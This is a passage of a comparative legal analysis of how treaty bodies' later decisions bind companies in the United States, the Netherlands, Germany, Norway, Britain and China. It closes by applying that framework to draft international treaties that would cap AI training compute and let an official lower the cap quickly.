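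The effect on the Endangered Species Act would be worse. Without later listings, its ban would cover only the species in the 1973 appendices and would no longer cover the rosewood species that the parties listed in 2016. Congress would have to pass a statute to restore them.

### McGinnis's four models

Lawyers disagree about how these objections fit together. McGinnis sorts the possible answers into four models for decisions that have direct force in American law:

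- Under the administrative law model, Congress by statute, or the president and the Senate by treaty, may give an international body this power if they do so clearly. Courts would read any doubtful grant narrowly.
- Under the categorical constraint model, nobody may give it, because the body's members have no American appointment and its tribunals are outside the federal courts.
- Under the categorical permission model, the Constitution imposes no special limit, because international officials act under international law.
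- Under the treaty model, which McGinnis prefers, the United States may give the power only by a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate approves.

He rejects an absolute ban because some shared problems, such as pollution, may need a body with real power, but he also rejects unlimited permission because it ignores the lack of accountability. He argues that a two-thirds vote would allow only delegations with broad support. It might also improve the bodies themselves, because other countries want the United States to join their treaties and would have a reason to build in the checks that senators demand.

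McGinnis begins his historical case with the Articles of Confederation, which governed the states before the Constitution. David Golove, a law professor, had pointed out that the Articles were a treaty among 13 sovereign states that delegated power to a common government. McGinnis concludes that people at the time understood that treaties could do this. Hamilton's defence of the Jay Treaty also supports this view, and he linked the breadth of the treaty power to the safeguard of a two-thirds vote.

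The Jay Treaty is good evidence that a treaty can set up a tribunal with binding powers, but much weaker evidence that it can set up a body that makes general rules, because the treaty's commissioners settled only particular disputes. The Articles of Confederation did delegate some rule-making, such as the regulation of trade with Indian tribes, but the states replaced them with a Constitution designed to separate the people who make laws from the people who apply them. The treaty model also leaves out the House of Representatives, which is odd for a theory so concerned with democratic control.

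The constitutionality of real arrangements depends on which model applies. The NAFTA panels rested on a statute passed by a simple majority of each house. They would be unconstitutional under the treaty model, as McGinnis suspects they should be, but constitutional under the administrative law model if the wording was clear. The Senate approved both CITES and MARPOL, but the clearest language giving their later changes domestic force is in statutes. The ozone statute is the safest because EPA's rules would survive even a categorical ban on giving foreign bodies direct power, unless a court decided that requiring EPA to follow the parties' decisions amounts to the same thing.

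Ku and Bradley start from the courts instead. Both treat international delegations as real and subject to the same structural limits as domestic ones, and both would avoid most of the constitutional problems by treating an international decision as not self-executing until Congress implements it. Ku goes further in a book with Yoo, where he proposes presuming that most modern treaties are not self-executing unless they explicitly provide otherwise. Ku and Bradley also disagree about the International Criminal Court. Bradley says handing over a suspect is like ordinary extradition, which delegates nothing. Ku doubts this, because the court might try an American for a crime that American prosecutors had declined to pursue.

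Daugirdas objects that this approach assumes Congress will act, although Bradley himself accepts that Congress finds it hard to legislate. If critics are right that Congress may not accept future decisions in advance, the United States can keep its promises only by passing a new law each time or by leaving the choice to the president. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in *NRDC v. EPA*, although Daugirdas reads the ruling as siding with the critics and thinks it was wrong to do so. In *Alaska v. Kerry*, the only American judge who clearly had to decide whether Congress may accept a treaty body's future amendments in advance held that it may.

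## How the Netherlands, Germany, Norway, Britain and China handle such decisions

American lawyers still disagree about whether a legislature may accept an international body's future decisions in advance. The Dutch, German and Norwegian constitutions expressly allow it, on conditions. Britain's Parliament can do it by ordinary statute, and China's constitution has no provision on the subject. This section lists the five states from most open to most closed, but the order depends partly on the subject. British shipping law, for example, is about as open as any area of Dutch law.

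### The Netherlands: binding once published

Articles 91 to 95 of the Dutch constitution deal with treaties. Under Article 91, the Netherlands cannot join a treaty without parliament's approval, but a statute may make exceptions, and parliament may approve by staying silent. Under a 1994 act, the government can send a treaty to both houses, and the treaty counts as approved after 30 days unless either house, or a fifth of the members of one house, asks for an explicit decision. The act also waives approval for changes to a treaty's annex that merely carry out the treaty, unless parliament reserved the right to approve them when it accepted the treaty. A vote that lowers a number in an annex will often fit that exemption, although a member of parliament could argue that a very large cut does more than carry out the treaty.

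Article 92 of the Dutch constitution lets a treaty give legislative, administrative and judicial powers to international institutions. If the treaty conflicts with the constitution, both houses of parliament must approve it by at least two-thirds of the votes cast.

Articles 93 and 94 then give the institutions' decisions domestic force. As translated in ITCILO's *Constitution of the Netherlands*, treaty provisions and international bodies' decisions "whose scope may encompass everyone" are binding after publication, and a conflicting national rule does not apply, even if it is a newer act of parliament. An American court would instead follow the later of a statute and a treaty. Article 95 leaves the method of publication to statute. Article 120 forbids judges to review whether a statute or a treaty is constitutional, so a Dutch company cannot raise in court the objections to delegation that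 American companies raise.

The main limit is the word "everyone", which Dutch courts interpret by asking whether a provision is unconditional and precise enough for a judge to apply as it stands. A rule that no person may make a listed substance would pass that test, but a cap on a national total, like those in the Montreal Protocol, probably would not.

A case about Iranian students shows that when an international decision leaves the government a choice, Dutch courts can check that choice against treaties. In December 2006 the Security Council's Resolution 1737 called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that could help Iran's nuclear programme. The Dutch government issued a regulation that barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and degree courses unless they obtained an exemption. Some of the people affected sued, and in December 2012 the Dutch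 Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that the regulation broke treaty bans on discrimination, and that the resolution could not justify it because the resolution had not told states to exclude people by nationality alone.

Non-binding decisions can also affect how courts interpret a treaty. In 2019 the same court held that the Dutch exemption for smoking rooms in cafés broke the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which requires effective protection from smoke in indoor public places. The convention does not mention smoking rooms, but the Dutch courts interpreted it using guidelines that its parties adopted in 2007, which reject such rooms as ineffective. In *NRDC v. EPA*, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit found no ambiguous treaty word that the parties' later decisions could clarify.

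The publication requirement can also cause disputes. Besselink, a constitutional lawyer in Amsterdam, writes that the Dutch constitution opens the legal order to EU law and the European human rights convention "nearly unconditionally", but notes cases about whether a technical standard available only for payment can bind individuals. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in 2022, in a Dutch dispute over how laboratories measure tar and nicotine in cigarettes. An EU directive required methods from the International Organization for Standardization, which sells its standards. The court held that the standards bound companies with access to them but not the general public, because the EU had not published them in its official journal. The ruling applied EU law, not Article 93, but a treaty body that defines its limits by a private measuring standard could face the same objection.

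### Germany: parliament approves a programme

Article 59(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires a federal statute for any treaty that regulates the country's political relations or concerns a subject of federal legislation. Article 24(1) lets the federation transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by statute. Article 23 covers the European Union.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treats the statute approving a treaty as consent to a programme. The treaty can develop without another vote as long as parliament could have foreseen the development when it approved the treaty. In 2001 the court applied this idea to NATO's new strategic concept, under which the alliance would take on crisis missions beyond the defence of its members. A left-wing group in the Bundestag, the elected chamber, argued that this changed the treaty and needed a new statute. The court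 disagreed, because the governments had not amended the treaty and the new missions stayed within its programme. If the government had agreed to something substantially outside the programme, it would have violated the Bundestag's rights.

The test resembles the American intelligible principle requirement, but German judges can apply it to each later development as well as to the original grant of power. It is also vague, and a government that negotiates a change has an incentive to see it as foreseeable.

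Parliament's approval binds Germany internationally but does not usually make each new decision a rule for companies. A statute often authorises a ministry to do that by ordinance, and Article 80 of the Basic Law requires the statute to define the content, purpose and scope of that power. The narcotics statute, for example, authorises the health ministry to change its drug lists when changes to the lists under the 1961 and 1971 UN conventions require it. The ministry does not need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states.

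The hardest German cases have concerned CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, which set up a Joint Committee with power to change parts of the agreement. In October 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) refused to stop the German government from voting for CETA in the Council, where the EU's member governments meet, but it set conditions. Only the parts clearly within the EU's powers could apply before ratification, and until the court gave its final ruling the government had to ensure "sufficient democratic legitimacy" for the committee's decisions. Germany also had to be able to end this provisional application on its own, according to the court's later press release, *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit application directed against the provisional application* (2022).

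By the time of the final ruling, on 9 February 2022, more than 190,000 people had joined the complaints. The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) rejected them all but explained at length why the committee worried it:

- The committee may amend CETA's protocols and annexes, which make up most of the agreement's length. It may also add new categories to the definition of intellectual property.
- CETA provides that the parties "may approve" such an amendment under their own procedures. The court found this ambiguous and thought that some amendments might need no approval at all.
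- The committee consists of representatives of the EU and Canada. It decides by mutual consent, so Canada cannot outvote the EU, but Germany has no seat.
- The Council settles the EU's position in the committee, normally by a qualified majority. Germany could therefore lose the vote in the Council and have no other way to influence the result.

The court reasoned that voters must be able to hold someone responsible for a decision. If no German official takes part in it, the Bundestag has nobody to question. The court thought it "doubtful" that the committee's decisions would have the democratic legitimacy and oversight that the Basic Law requires.

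The court did not have to settle the point, because the EU's governments had declared when they approved provisional application that they would adopt any position in the committee "by common accord", which gave Germany a veto. The European Commission had also promised not to propose amendments or binding interpretations, at least until the court had ruled.

CETA prevents anyone from relying on it directly in a domestic court. A committee decision would therefore bind the EU and its members but would not by itself impose a new duty on a German company. The German court still saw a constitutional problem. Its position is closer to Swaine's than to that of McGinnis, who is concerned only with decisions that have domestic force.

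The reasoning could also cause difficulty for treaties with majority voting, where Germany has a seat but can be outvoted. It probably does not threaten the Montreal Protocol, because parliament could read in the protocol which limits the parties may adjust and on what evidence, while CETA's committee covers nearly all of trade policy. The court has left that distinction unresolved. In January 2024 three German organisations announced a new constitutional complaint, directed at CETA's "committee system and the arbitration tribunals", according to Agence Europe's *Three German NGOs lodge a constitutional appeal against ratification of CETA* (2024).

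### Norway: three-quarters, unless the transfer is small

Norway's parliament, the Storting, can accept an international body's power under two articles of the constitution. Article 115 lets it allow an organisation that Norway belongs to, or will join, to exercise powers that normally belong to the Norwegian state. At least two-thirds of the members must be present, and three-quarters of those voting must agree. Article 26 requires only a simple majority for other important treaties. The Storting has long also used Article 26 for transfers of power that are "of limited significance".

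In *No to the EU v. The State* (2023), usually called the ACER case, the Supreme Court of Norway distinguished decisions that bind *in* Norway from those that bind only *on* Norway. Article 115 mainly covers the first kind, which apply to people and companies without any further Norwegian decision. Decisions that bind only *on* Norway create a duty towards other states, and the Storting can usually accept them by a simple majority. However, the court had warned in a 2021 advisory opinion that the government's power to commit the country in this way is "hardly unlimited".

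The case concerned a package of EU energy laws from 2009. Norway is not an EU member but takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. The package set up ACER, an agency that can settle disputes between national energy regulators about cross-border power cables. For Norway the chain is longer:

1. ACER prepares a draft decision.
2. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA), which supervises Norway's compliance with the EEA Agreement, adopts the same decision or nearly the same one.
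3. Norway's energy regulator must carry it out through a decision of its own, addressed mostly to Statnett, the state-owned grid company.

ESA could also demand information directly from energy companies and fine those that refused up to 1% of turnover.

On 22 March 2018 the Storting voted 72 to 24 against requiring a three-quarters majority, and it then approved the package under Article 26. The campaign group No to the EU sued, arguing that the package would affect electricity prices and security of supply, and that the transfer was therefore far from limited.

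All 17 justices who heard the case ruled for the state. They considered the kind of power transferred, how far it extends, whether Norway takes part on equal terms, whether Norwegian authorities can repair any harm, and how much the subject matters to society. ESA could not set electricity prices or order Norway to build cables. It could decide technical questions about existing cables, and only if the national regulators had failed to agree within six months or had jointly asked for a decision. The effect of these decisions on prices would be marginal compared with that of the cables themselves and the common market. The power to impose fines was a more typical transfer, but very narrow.

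The court, like both parties, accepted that the regulator's duty to carry out ESA's decisions amounted to a transfer of power, though a borderline one. The duty resembles an ordinary international obligation because ESA formally addresses another public authority, not a company, and Norwegian courts can review what the regulator then does. But EEA law requires the regulator to be independent, so Norwegian ministers cannot tell it to refuse. EPA's duty to follow a stricter Montreal adjustment is similar, except that Congress imposed it by statute on an agency whose head the president can dismiss.

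No to the EU wanted the Storting to count earlier transfers of power in the same field, because small transfers can add up to a large one. The court recognised the risk of circumvention but found no such duty in the constitution's text, its drafting history or the Storting's practice. It left open whether there might be exceptions. The Storting had by then approved 22 transfers in the EEA field by simple majority, and had used the three-quarters procedure only twice for major treaties since adopting it in 1962. A government that needs to avoid the higher majority therefore has much to gain from dividing a project into stages.

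The court also held that if the Storting, Norway's parliament, has properly examined a transfer and found it limited, judges will overrule that finding only if it is wrong beyond reasonable doubt. The court did not need that rule here because it thought the case was clear.

A vote by treaty parties to lower a national production limit would normally bind only Norway as a state. The Storting could accept this voting procedure by a simple majority, and companies would have no new duty until a Norwegian authority acted under a Norwegian statute. If the same treaty let inspectors fine Norwegian companies directly, the Storting might well need a three-quarters majority.

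### Britain: nothing without a statute, and sometimes everything with one

Britain is the standard example of a dualist state, so a treaty-body decision does not change domestic law until Parliament acts or a minister uses a power that Parliament has granted. Parliament may grant that power in very broad terms, because British courts cannot strike down its statutes. But the courts can interpret broad terms narrowly, as they did in *Ahmed*.

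In Britain, section 1 of the United Nations Act 1946 lets the government give effect to Security Council measures by Order in Council, a form of executive legislation. An order may contain whatever appears "necessary or expedient" for applying the measures. The government must lay it before Parliament for information, but neither house votes on it. In 1999 a House of Commons committee asked for such votes. The government refused, because Britain would breach its obligations if Parliament rejected an order.

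After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury used this power to freeze the assets of individuals. One order of 2006 covered anyone whom the Treasury reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. Another automatically covered everyone on a UN list of people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban. People on that list had no right to know why they were there or to challenge the listing before a judge. One man had no access to any money from September 2005. His wife had to live on welfare benefits and, until shortly before the judgment, report every item of household spending to the Treasury. Another state had put him on the list, and the British government was trying to get him removed while its own order kept his assets frozen.

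In *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others (FC)* (2010), the UK Supreme Court unanimously struck down the whole first order and, by six votes to one, the automatic freeze in the second. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, relied on the principle of legality, under which general words in a statute do not authorise serious interference with fundamental rights unless Parliament makes that intention clear. The 1946 debates had been about sanctions against aggressive states, and nobody had discussed freezing the assets of people in Britain.

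One order failed because the Treasury had added a test of reasonable suspicion, whereas the Security Council had required states to freeze the assets of people who commit terrorist acts. The other order, which froze assets automatically, went no further than the Council's resolutions but failed because it denied people access to a court. Lord Brown dissented on the second order because the unfairness followed unavoidably from the resolutions, which Britain had to obey.

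Lord Hope also pointed out that the British government has a seat on the Security Council. A government with unlimited power to apply such resolutions could help write a rule abroad and then impose it at home without Parliament's approval, which he called "wholly unacceptable" in the judgment. The same criticism could apply to any treaty body on which ministers vote, though it is weaker if the rule concerns machinery rather than people's liberty.

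The Treasury then asked the UK Supreme Court to delay the effect of its ruling, but the court refused to adopt a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Within two weeks, Parliament passed an emergency statute to keep the freezes on suspected terrorists in place. The *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* (2018) now deals expressly with people named by the UN. Rules under it cover everyone who is on the UN's al-Qaida list "for the time being", so a new listing takes effect in Britain automatically, much as it did before *Ahmed*. But Parliament has now authorised this in clear words and given the people concerned a route to a court.

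According to the government's explanatory note *Section 106*, Britain had been slow to copy amendments to maritime conventions into its own regulations, and inspectors in foreign ports were holding up British ships as a result. In 2015 Parliament added section 306A to the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*. It expressly lets ministers write regulations that refer to an international instrument "as modified from time to time", so that the regulations also cover later amendments. British lawyers call this kind of dynamic incorporation an ambulatory reference.

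Ministers used the power in 2018 for the convention on load lines, the marks on a ship's side that show how heavily it may be loaded. Taking a ship to sea in breach of the technical annexes is a criminal offence under the regulations, so a vote at the International Maritime Organization can change what is a crime in British waters. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (International Load Line Convention) (Amendment) Regulations* (2018) lists the safeguards. Officials assess each proposed amendment before it takes effect and consult shipowners and unions on Britain's negotiating position. Ministers announce the change to both houses in advance and can ask Parliament to stop it from becoming British law.

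Shipowners supported the arrangement. The RMT, a transport workers' union, opposed it because nobody could know what future amendments would contain. This is the nondelegation objection, and the department's answer only partly meets it. Parliament has to pass something to stop an amendment, the government controls most of Parliament's timetable, and stopping the amendment at home would leave Britain in breach unless it had also objected internationally.

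British drafting has become more careful. The UK Government's draft *Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2027* refer to one chapter of the SOLAS convention "as modified from time to time". A change counts only if it takes effect under the convention's amendment article, and only from the date it comes into force. This avoids the oddity in the American ozone statute, which includes an adjustment as soon as the parties adopt it.

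No British court appears to have ruled on section 306A. A challenge like the one in *Ahmed* would be difficult, because Parliament has expressly authorised references to future versions. It would be easier if an amendment affected fundamental rights, for example by creating a power to search crew members' cabins, because ministers would then need to show that Parliament had also intended to allow such effects.

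### China: the government acts, and the law is mostly silent

China's constitution specifies who makes treaties but not what effect they have in domestic law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's yearly sessions, ratifies important treaties. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many of the others.

China's treaty-procedure law of 1990 divides the approval of treaties between the Standing Committee and the State Council. The Standing Committee must ratify a treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese statutes, for instance. The law applies the same procedure to amending or leaving a treaty as to joining it. This works well for an amendment that China has to accept before it takes effect. How the procedure applies to a Montreal adjustment is much less clear, because the adjustment binds China without any act of acceptance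 for either body to approve.

The Foreign Relations Law, in force since 1 July 2023, did not fill that gap. Article 30 commits China to carrying out its treaties in good faith but forbids treaties that conflict with the constitution. Under Article 31, the state takes "appropriate measures" to apply treaties, but applying them must not harm national sovereignty, security or the public interest. An official could cite that condition to delay an unwelcome decision, although it would be no defence against other states.

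Only Article 35 deals with the decisions of an international body, and it covers binding Security Council sanctions resolutions. The foreign ministry issues and publishes a notice, and then other ministries and provincial governments carry out the sanctions within their own powers. People and organisations in China must follow the notice and the measures taken to carry it out, and must not violate the resolution. That last duty could mean that a resolution binds companies directly. But the article puts publication first and sets no deadline for it, so a company could reasonably argue that it has no duty until the notice appears.

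China was already doing much the same before 2023. On 5 August 2017 the Security Council banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood in Resolution 2371. Nine days later, on 14 August, China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced a ban on importing those goods under the foreign trade law, effective the next day. Chinese importers therefore had a domestic announcement to follow, though it came more slowly than the American orders on Iraq in 1990, which took three days.

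Drug and chemical lists depend on ministries in the same way. In March 2022 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to control three chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the decision bound the parties to the 1988 convention from that November. China added them to its own list of controlled precursors with effect from 1 September 2024, 21 months after the obligation began. China can also act first, as it did when it controlled carfentanil, an extremely strong opioid, in March 2017, a year before the UN commission did.

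China's industry ministry keeps a list of chemicals monitored under the chemical weapons treaty. It issued a new version in June 2020, the month the parties' decision on novichok agents took effect, while the American rule came seven months late. The environment ministry and other agencies keep a list of controlled ozone-depleting substances and hand out production quotas. In each field, Chinese companies follow the Chinese list rather than the treaty.

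Chinese courts do little to fill the gaps. The Supreme People's Court's December 2023 rules on applying treaties cover only civil and commercial disputes with a foreign element. The statute on suing the government excludes suits over rules that apply to everyone and over "acts of state" in foreign affairs. It would therefore be hard for a company to challenge a new list, and at least as hard for an environmental group to make a ministry adopt one.

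The main Chinese statutes do not specify whether a decision other than a Security Council sanction is law, whether and how soon a ministry must follow it, or whether it prevails over a conflicting statute. Lawyers can infer that China generally waits for a domestic measure, but they cannot point to a rule that requires the state to adopt one.

### The five systems and the four outcomes

No country belongs entirely to one outcome, because the result depends on the statute and on how the international decision is worded:

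| What a new decision does at home | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Applies at once | Netherlands, if published and precise enough to bind everyone; Britain, for load lines and people on the UN's al-Qaida list; Norway, for ESA's fines on energy companies |
| Obliges an agency to act | Norway, for ESA's decisions on power cables; China, for Security Council sanctions, though nobody can readily enforce the duty |
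| Permits an agency to act | Germany, for the UN drug lists; Britain, under the 1946 Act; China, for drug and chemical lists |
| Does nothing until the legislature acts | Britain, by default; Germany and Norway, where no statute gives a ministry the power |

Overall, the Netherlands belongs in the first row and Britain in the last. Germany usually belongs in the third, because its statutes often give ministries the power to follow a list. Norway falls between the third and the last, except for its energy regulator. China belongs in the third in practice, but its law is too incomplete to be sure.

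The wording of the treaty can matter more than the country. If the parties to a treaty cut a limit on each country's total production, a manufacturer would probably have no immediate duty in any of the five states, even the Netherlands. If the treaty instead provided that no person may produce more than a stated amount, and the parties lowered that amount, a Dutch manufacturer would have to obey the new figure once the government published it. A British manufacturer would have to obey it only if a statute or regulation already referred to the treaty as modified from time to time. In Germany, Norway and China, the manufacturer would normally not have to obey it until a domestic rule required it.

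## What would happen in law if a treaty body lowered an AI compute limit

No treaty yet limits how much computation a company may use to train an AI model. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, have published two drafts of one. Both would ban the largest training runs and let an international official lower the limit immediately. That is much faster than the Montreal Protocol or the shipping conventions allow for any change. The drafts contain very little about domestic law.

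### Two drafts with the same limit

The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the book draft), accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the US–China draft; Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a version built around the United States and China.

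Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. They ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23, and they require countries to report runs above 10^22 in advance. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit, according to Scher and colleagues.

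The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff, may change these limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, and what happens after that depends on the draft:

| | Book draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
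| Keeping a change after 30 days | A majority of members present and voting | Both countries must approve |
| Amending the treaty's text | No party may object | The council's members must agree |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency has 30 days to respond, which it can extend; silence means approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |

In the book draft, ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes can keep a lower limit in place. The United States has one vote and no veto.

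Neither draft sets a floor for the limit or forbids the Director-General from reissuing a change that has lapsed. An emergency cut doesn't require the scientific assessments or the six months' notice that come before a Montreal Protocol adjustment. Both AI drafts provide for tests of new models to inform the limits, but the Director-General doesn't have to wait for them. A country can't opt out of a cut without leaving the treaty, which requires 12 months' notice. It must then give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

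### Almost nothing about domestic law

Neither draft has an article on signature, ratification or entry into force. An American president might therefore send the agreement to the Senate, seek majority approval from both houses of Congress, or try to join without congressional approval. The drafts also don't specify what effect the compute limits would have in national courts.

Article IX, on research, contains the only direct instruction to legislate. Both drafts restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Each country must give an agency the job of penalising people who break those restrictions, and must pass any statutes the penalties need. Article IV, on training, contains no such instruction. A duty to "ban" something still more naturally includes a duty to pass a law where the country needs one, although it could be argued from the omission that the training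 ban works without a statute.

Scher and colleagues mention the chemical weapons statute of 1998 and the ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act as American precedents for restricting private companies under a treaty. Only the ozone provisions take account of later international decisions. An AI statute modelled on the chemical weapons statute's list would therefore not include any later cut to the compute limit.

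The *If Anyone Builds It* draft states that its authors are not well-versed in international law, and both drafts leave much of the detail to annexes and expert review, so it would be unfair to read too much into these gaps. But a government that adopted either text as it stands would have to settle nearly all the domestic questions itself.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To hold capability constant, the treaty body would have to set the limit after *t* years at 10^24 ÷ 3^*t*:

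| Years after the treaty starts | Limit in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 |

After a little over four years, the ban would reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for mandatory reporting. A university laboratory with 16 Nvidia H100 chips can do that much training in about a week.

The real cuts might be smaller, because the restrictions on research should slow the trend if they work. Cuts could also come much more suddenly. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would justify cutting the limit to about 1.4×10^23 at once. In an ordinary month the trend would justify a cut of only about 9%, so the emergency power makes most sense as a response to a breakthrough.

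### One training run under four kinds of American law

Suppose the United States has joined one of these treaties. A year later, the Director-General cuts the limit from 10^24 to 3.3×10^23 FLOP, and the council keeps the change. An American company is about to start a training run of 5×10^23 FLOP, which the old limit allowed. It has already made the reports and obtained the approvals the treaty requires. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take about six days on 1,000 H100 chips.

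Article IV requires the United States to ban training runs above the limit and not to permit any company in its jurisdiction to carry one out. The United States can breach the duty to ban these runs before anyone trains anything, because the lower limit applies immediately and neither draft allows time for legislation.

If Congress has passed no statute, the run is lawful under US law, but the United States is in breach of the treaty. It was already in breach before the limit was lowered, because it had never banned runs above 10^24 either. After *Medellín*, the president cannot solve this by ordering the company to stop unless Congress has already granted a power to do so. The existing powers look weak. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and a power to require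 reports is much narrower than a power to forbid training. Scher and colleagues list export licences and secrecy orders on patents among the existing tools for restricting research. Those tools mostly control who may learn about a technology, so they would be poorly suited to stopping a company from training a model on its own chips.

A fixed compute limit in a statute keeps the United States in compliance only until the treaty body first lowers its own limit. If Congress banned runs above 10^24 when the country joined, the United States would comply for a year. After the cut, a run of 5×10^23 would still be lawful because it is below the statutory limit, but the United States would be in breach of the treaty until Congress lowered that limit. On the threefold trend, Congress would have to do so about once a year.

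Congress could instead use dynamic incorporation and ban any run above the limit currently in force under the treaty. The run would be illegal from the day of the cut, and the United States would not be in breach as long as it enforced the ban. Only this arrangement changes domestic law whenever the treaty limit changes, but it can be harsh on companies. A developer that had already used 4×10^23 FLOP when the limit fell could comply only by stopping, and could start again if the council let the cut lapse after 30 days. Neither draft requires the Director-General to publish a change before it takes effect, and courts would be reluctant to punish anyone for exceeding a limit they had no way of knowing about.

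Criminal penalties would make a nondelegation challenge much stronger. The drug orders in *Touby* took effect only after 30 days' notice. Under the AI drafts, the 30 days come after the change has taken effect, and the official who makes the change does not work for the American government.

The fourth possibility is a duty like EPA's, under which an American agency must issue a rule at least as strict as the treaty limit. Until the rule takes effect, the run stays lawful and the United States is in breach of the treaty. A company that needs six days could finish the run long before then. Rules usually take effect after a 30-day wait, so an emergency cut could lapse before the rule applied, even if the agency wrote the rule overnight. The agency could claim an exception for good cause or foreign affairs, and in a real emergency it would have a good chance of succeeding. But if it took 27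 months, as EPA did with its HCFC rule, the limit needed to hold capability constant would fall almost twelvefold in that time.

| American law | Is the run lawful after the cut? | Is the United States in breach? | What would end the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statute | Yes | Yes, and it was before the cut | A statute |
| Fixed limit of 10^24 | Yes | Yes, from the day of the cut | A new statute |
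| Dynamic incorporation | No | No, if it enforces the ban | |
| Agency must follow | Yes, until the new rule applies | Yes, until the new rule applies | The agency's rule |

A breach of this treaty could have far worse consequences than a late ozone rule. Under both drafts, the parties must assume that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Article XII then lets any party take "Protective Actions" to stop it. Sanctions and other pressure normally come first, but the article also covers cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A party can act without the council's approval, and the council reviews the action afterwards. So if the United States were late in issuing a rule to match a lowered limit, a training run that was still legal there could give another country a treaty-based argument for sabotaging it. Protective actions must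 be necessary and proportionate, and it is hard to see how an attack on a run that was permitted the week before could meet that test, but the other country could still make the argument.

### Is "agrees to ban and prohibit" a promise or a rule?

The first case in the table assumes that the treaty does not bind the company directly. Article IV of both drafts begins, "Each Party agrees to ban and prohibit AI training above the following thresholds". "Agrees to ban" looks like the same kind of promise as "undertakes to comply" in *Medellín*. The sentence is addressed to countries rather than developers, and a country that has agreed to a ban must still impose it.

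A lawyer could make some arguments for direct effect. The limit is a precise number that applies to each training run, so a judge would not have to divide a national total among companies, as a judge would under the Montreal Protocol. The definitions in the US–China draft also describe the threshold as the amount "above which training runs are prohibited", which could be read to mean that the treaty itself prohibits them.

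The drafts also include an example of a directly applicable rule. Article X, which protects whistleblowers, makes any contract term meant to stop them from reporting violations "void and unenforceable". A judge could refuse to enforce such a term based on the treaty alone. By comparison, the training ban reads even more like an instruction to governments.

The US–China draft changes many uses of "shall" in the book draft to the present tense. For example, each party "prohibits" the development of superintelligence, rather than "shall prohibit" it. Dropping "shall" could count against direct effect, as its absence did in *Medellín*, but the present tense could also suggest a rule that already applies, as in *Percheman*. The opening words of Article IV are identical in both drafts, so the change probably does not affect the compute limit.

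A court would very likely hold that the original limit of 10^24 needs a statute to bind companies. The argument that a later limit would bind them without one is even weaker. Both drafts clearly allow the number to change, but neither provides that the new number binds companies, and a court that followed *Medellín* would expect to see that in the text.

### What an American veto changes

Under the book draft, the other members of the council could outvote the United States and keep the lower limit in force. Under the US–China draft, the limit goes back up after 30 days unless both countries approve the cut. The cut therefore lapses if the United States does nothing, whereas under MARPOL the United States must object by a deadline.

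The veto would probably help the government defend a statute that automatically adopted the treaty's limits, as the power to object did in *Alaska v. Kerry*. The Supreme Court's 2025 condition for relying on outsiders is that nothing takes effect without the agency's approval. Lasting cuts under the US–China draft also come close to meeting that condition, because an American representative has to agree to each one.

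Emergency cuts would not meet a requirement of prior US consent, since they apply for up to 30 days before anyone in Washington has agreed. The US–China draft gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so the United States could argue that it may cancel an emergency cut on the first day. China could answer that the 30-day rule is an exception to the veto. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says emergency changes last "up to thirty days", which fits either reading. The drafters should settle this point, because emergency cuts are the most likely to take effect while a company is in the middle of a training run.

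The veto does not give a lower limit any force in domestic law. If Congress has passed no statute, the company may go ahead with its run even if the president's representative voted for the lower limit. The executive also controls the veto, unless Congress arranges otherwise. A president who wanted tighter rules than Congress would pass could agree them with Beijing, and a statute with dynamic incorporation would then apply them to American companies. Lord Hope criticised the British government for using Security Council resolutions in a similar way. The two governments could also agree to raise the limit, and a statute that simply adopted whatever limit was in force would then permit runs that Congress had meant to ban.

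China has the same veto. If the United States wanted to keep an emergency cut and China refused, the international limit would return to 10^24 after 30 days. Congress could still impose the lower limit on American companies, because the treaty allows countries to set stricter limits than its own.

The US–China draft also gives foreign officials a say in individual companies' training runs. A run between 10^22 FLOP and the limit cannot start until both American and Chinese inspectors approve it in writing, and either side may refuse or demand changes. If Congress gave a Chinese inspector's refusal the force of law, the appointments objection would be much more serious than it is for a yearly meeting of states, because the inspector would be deciding an American company's application on American soil without an American appointment.

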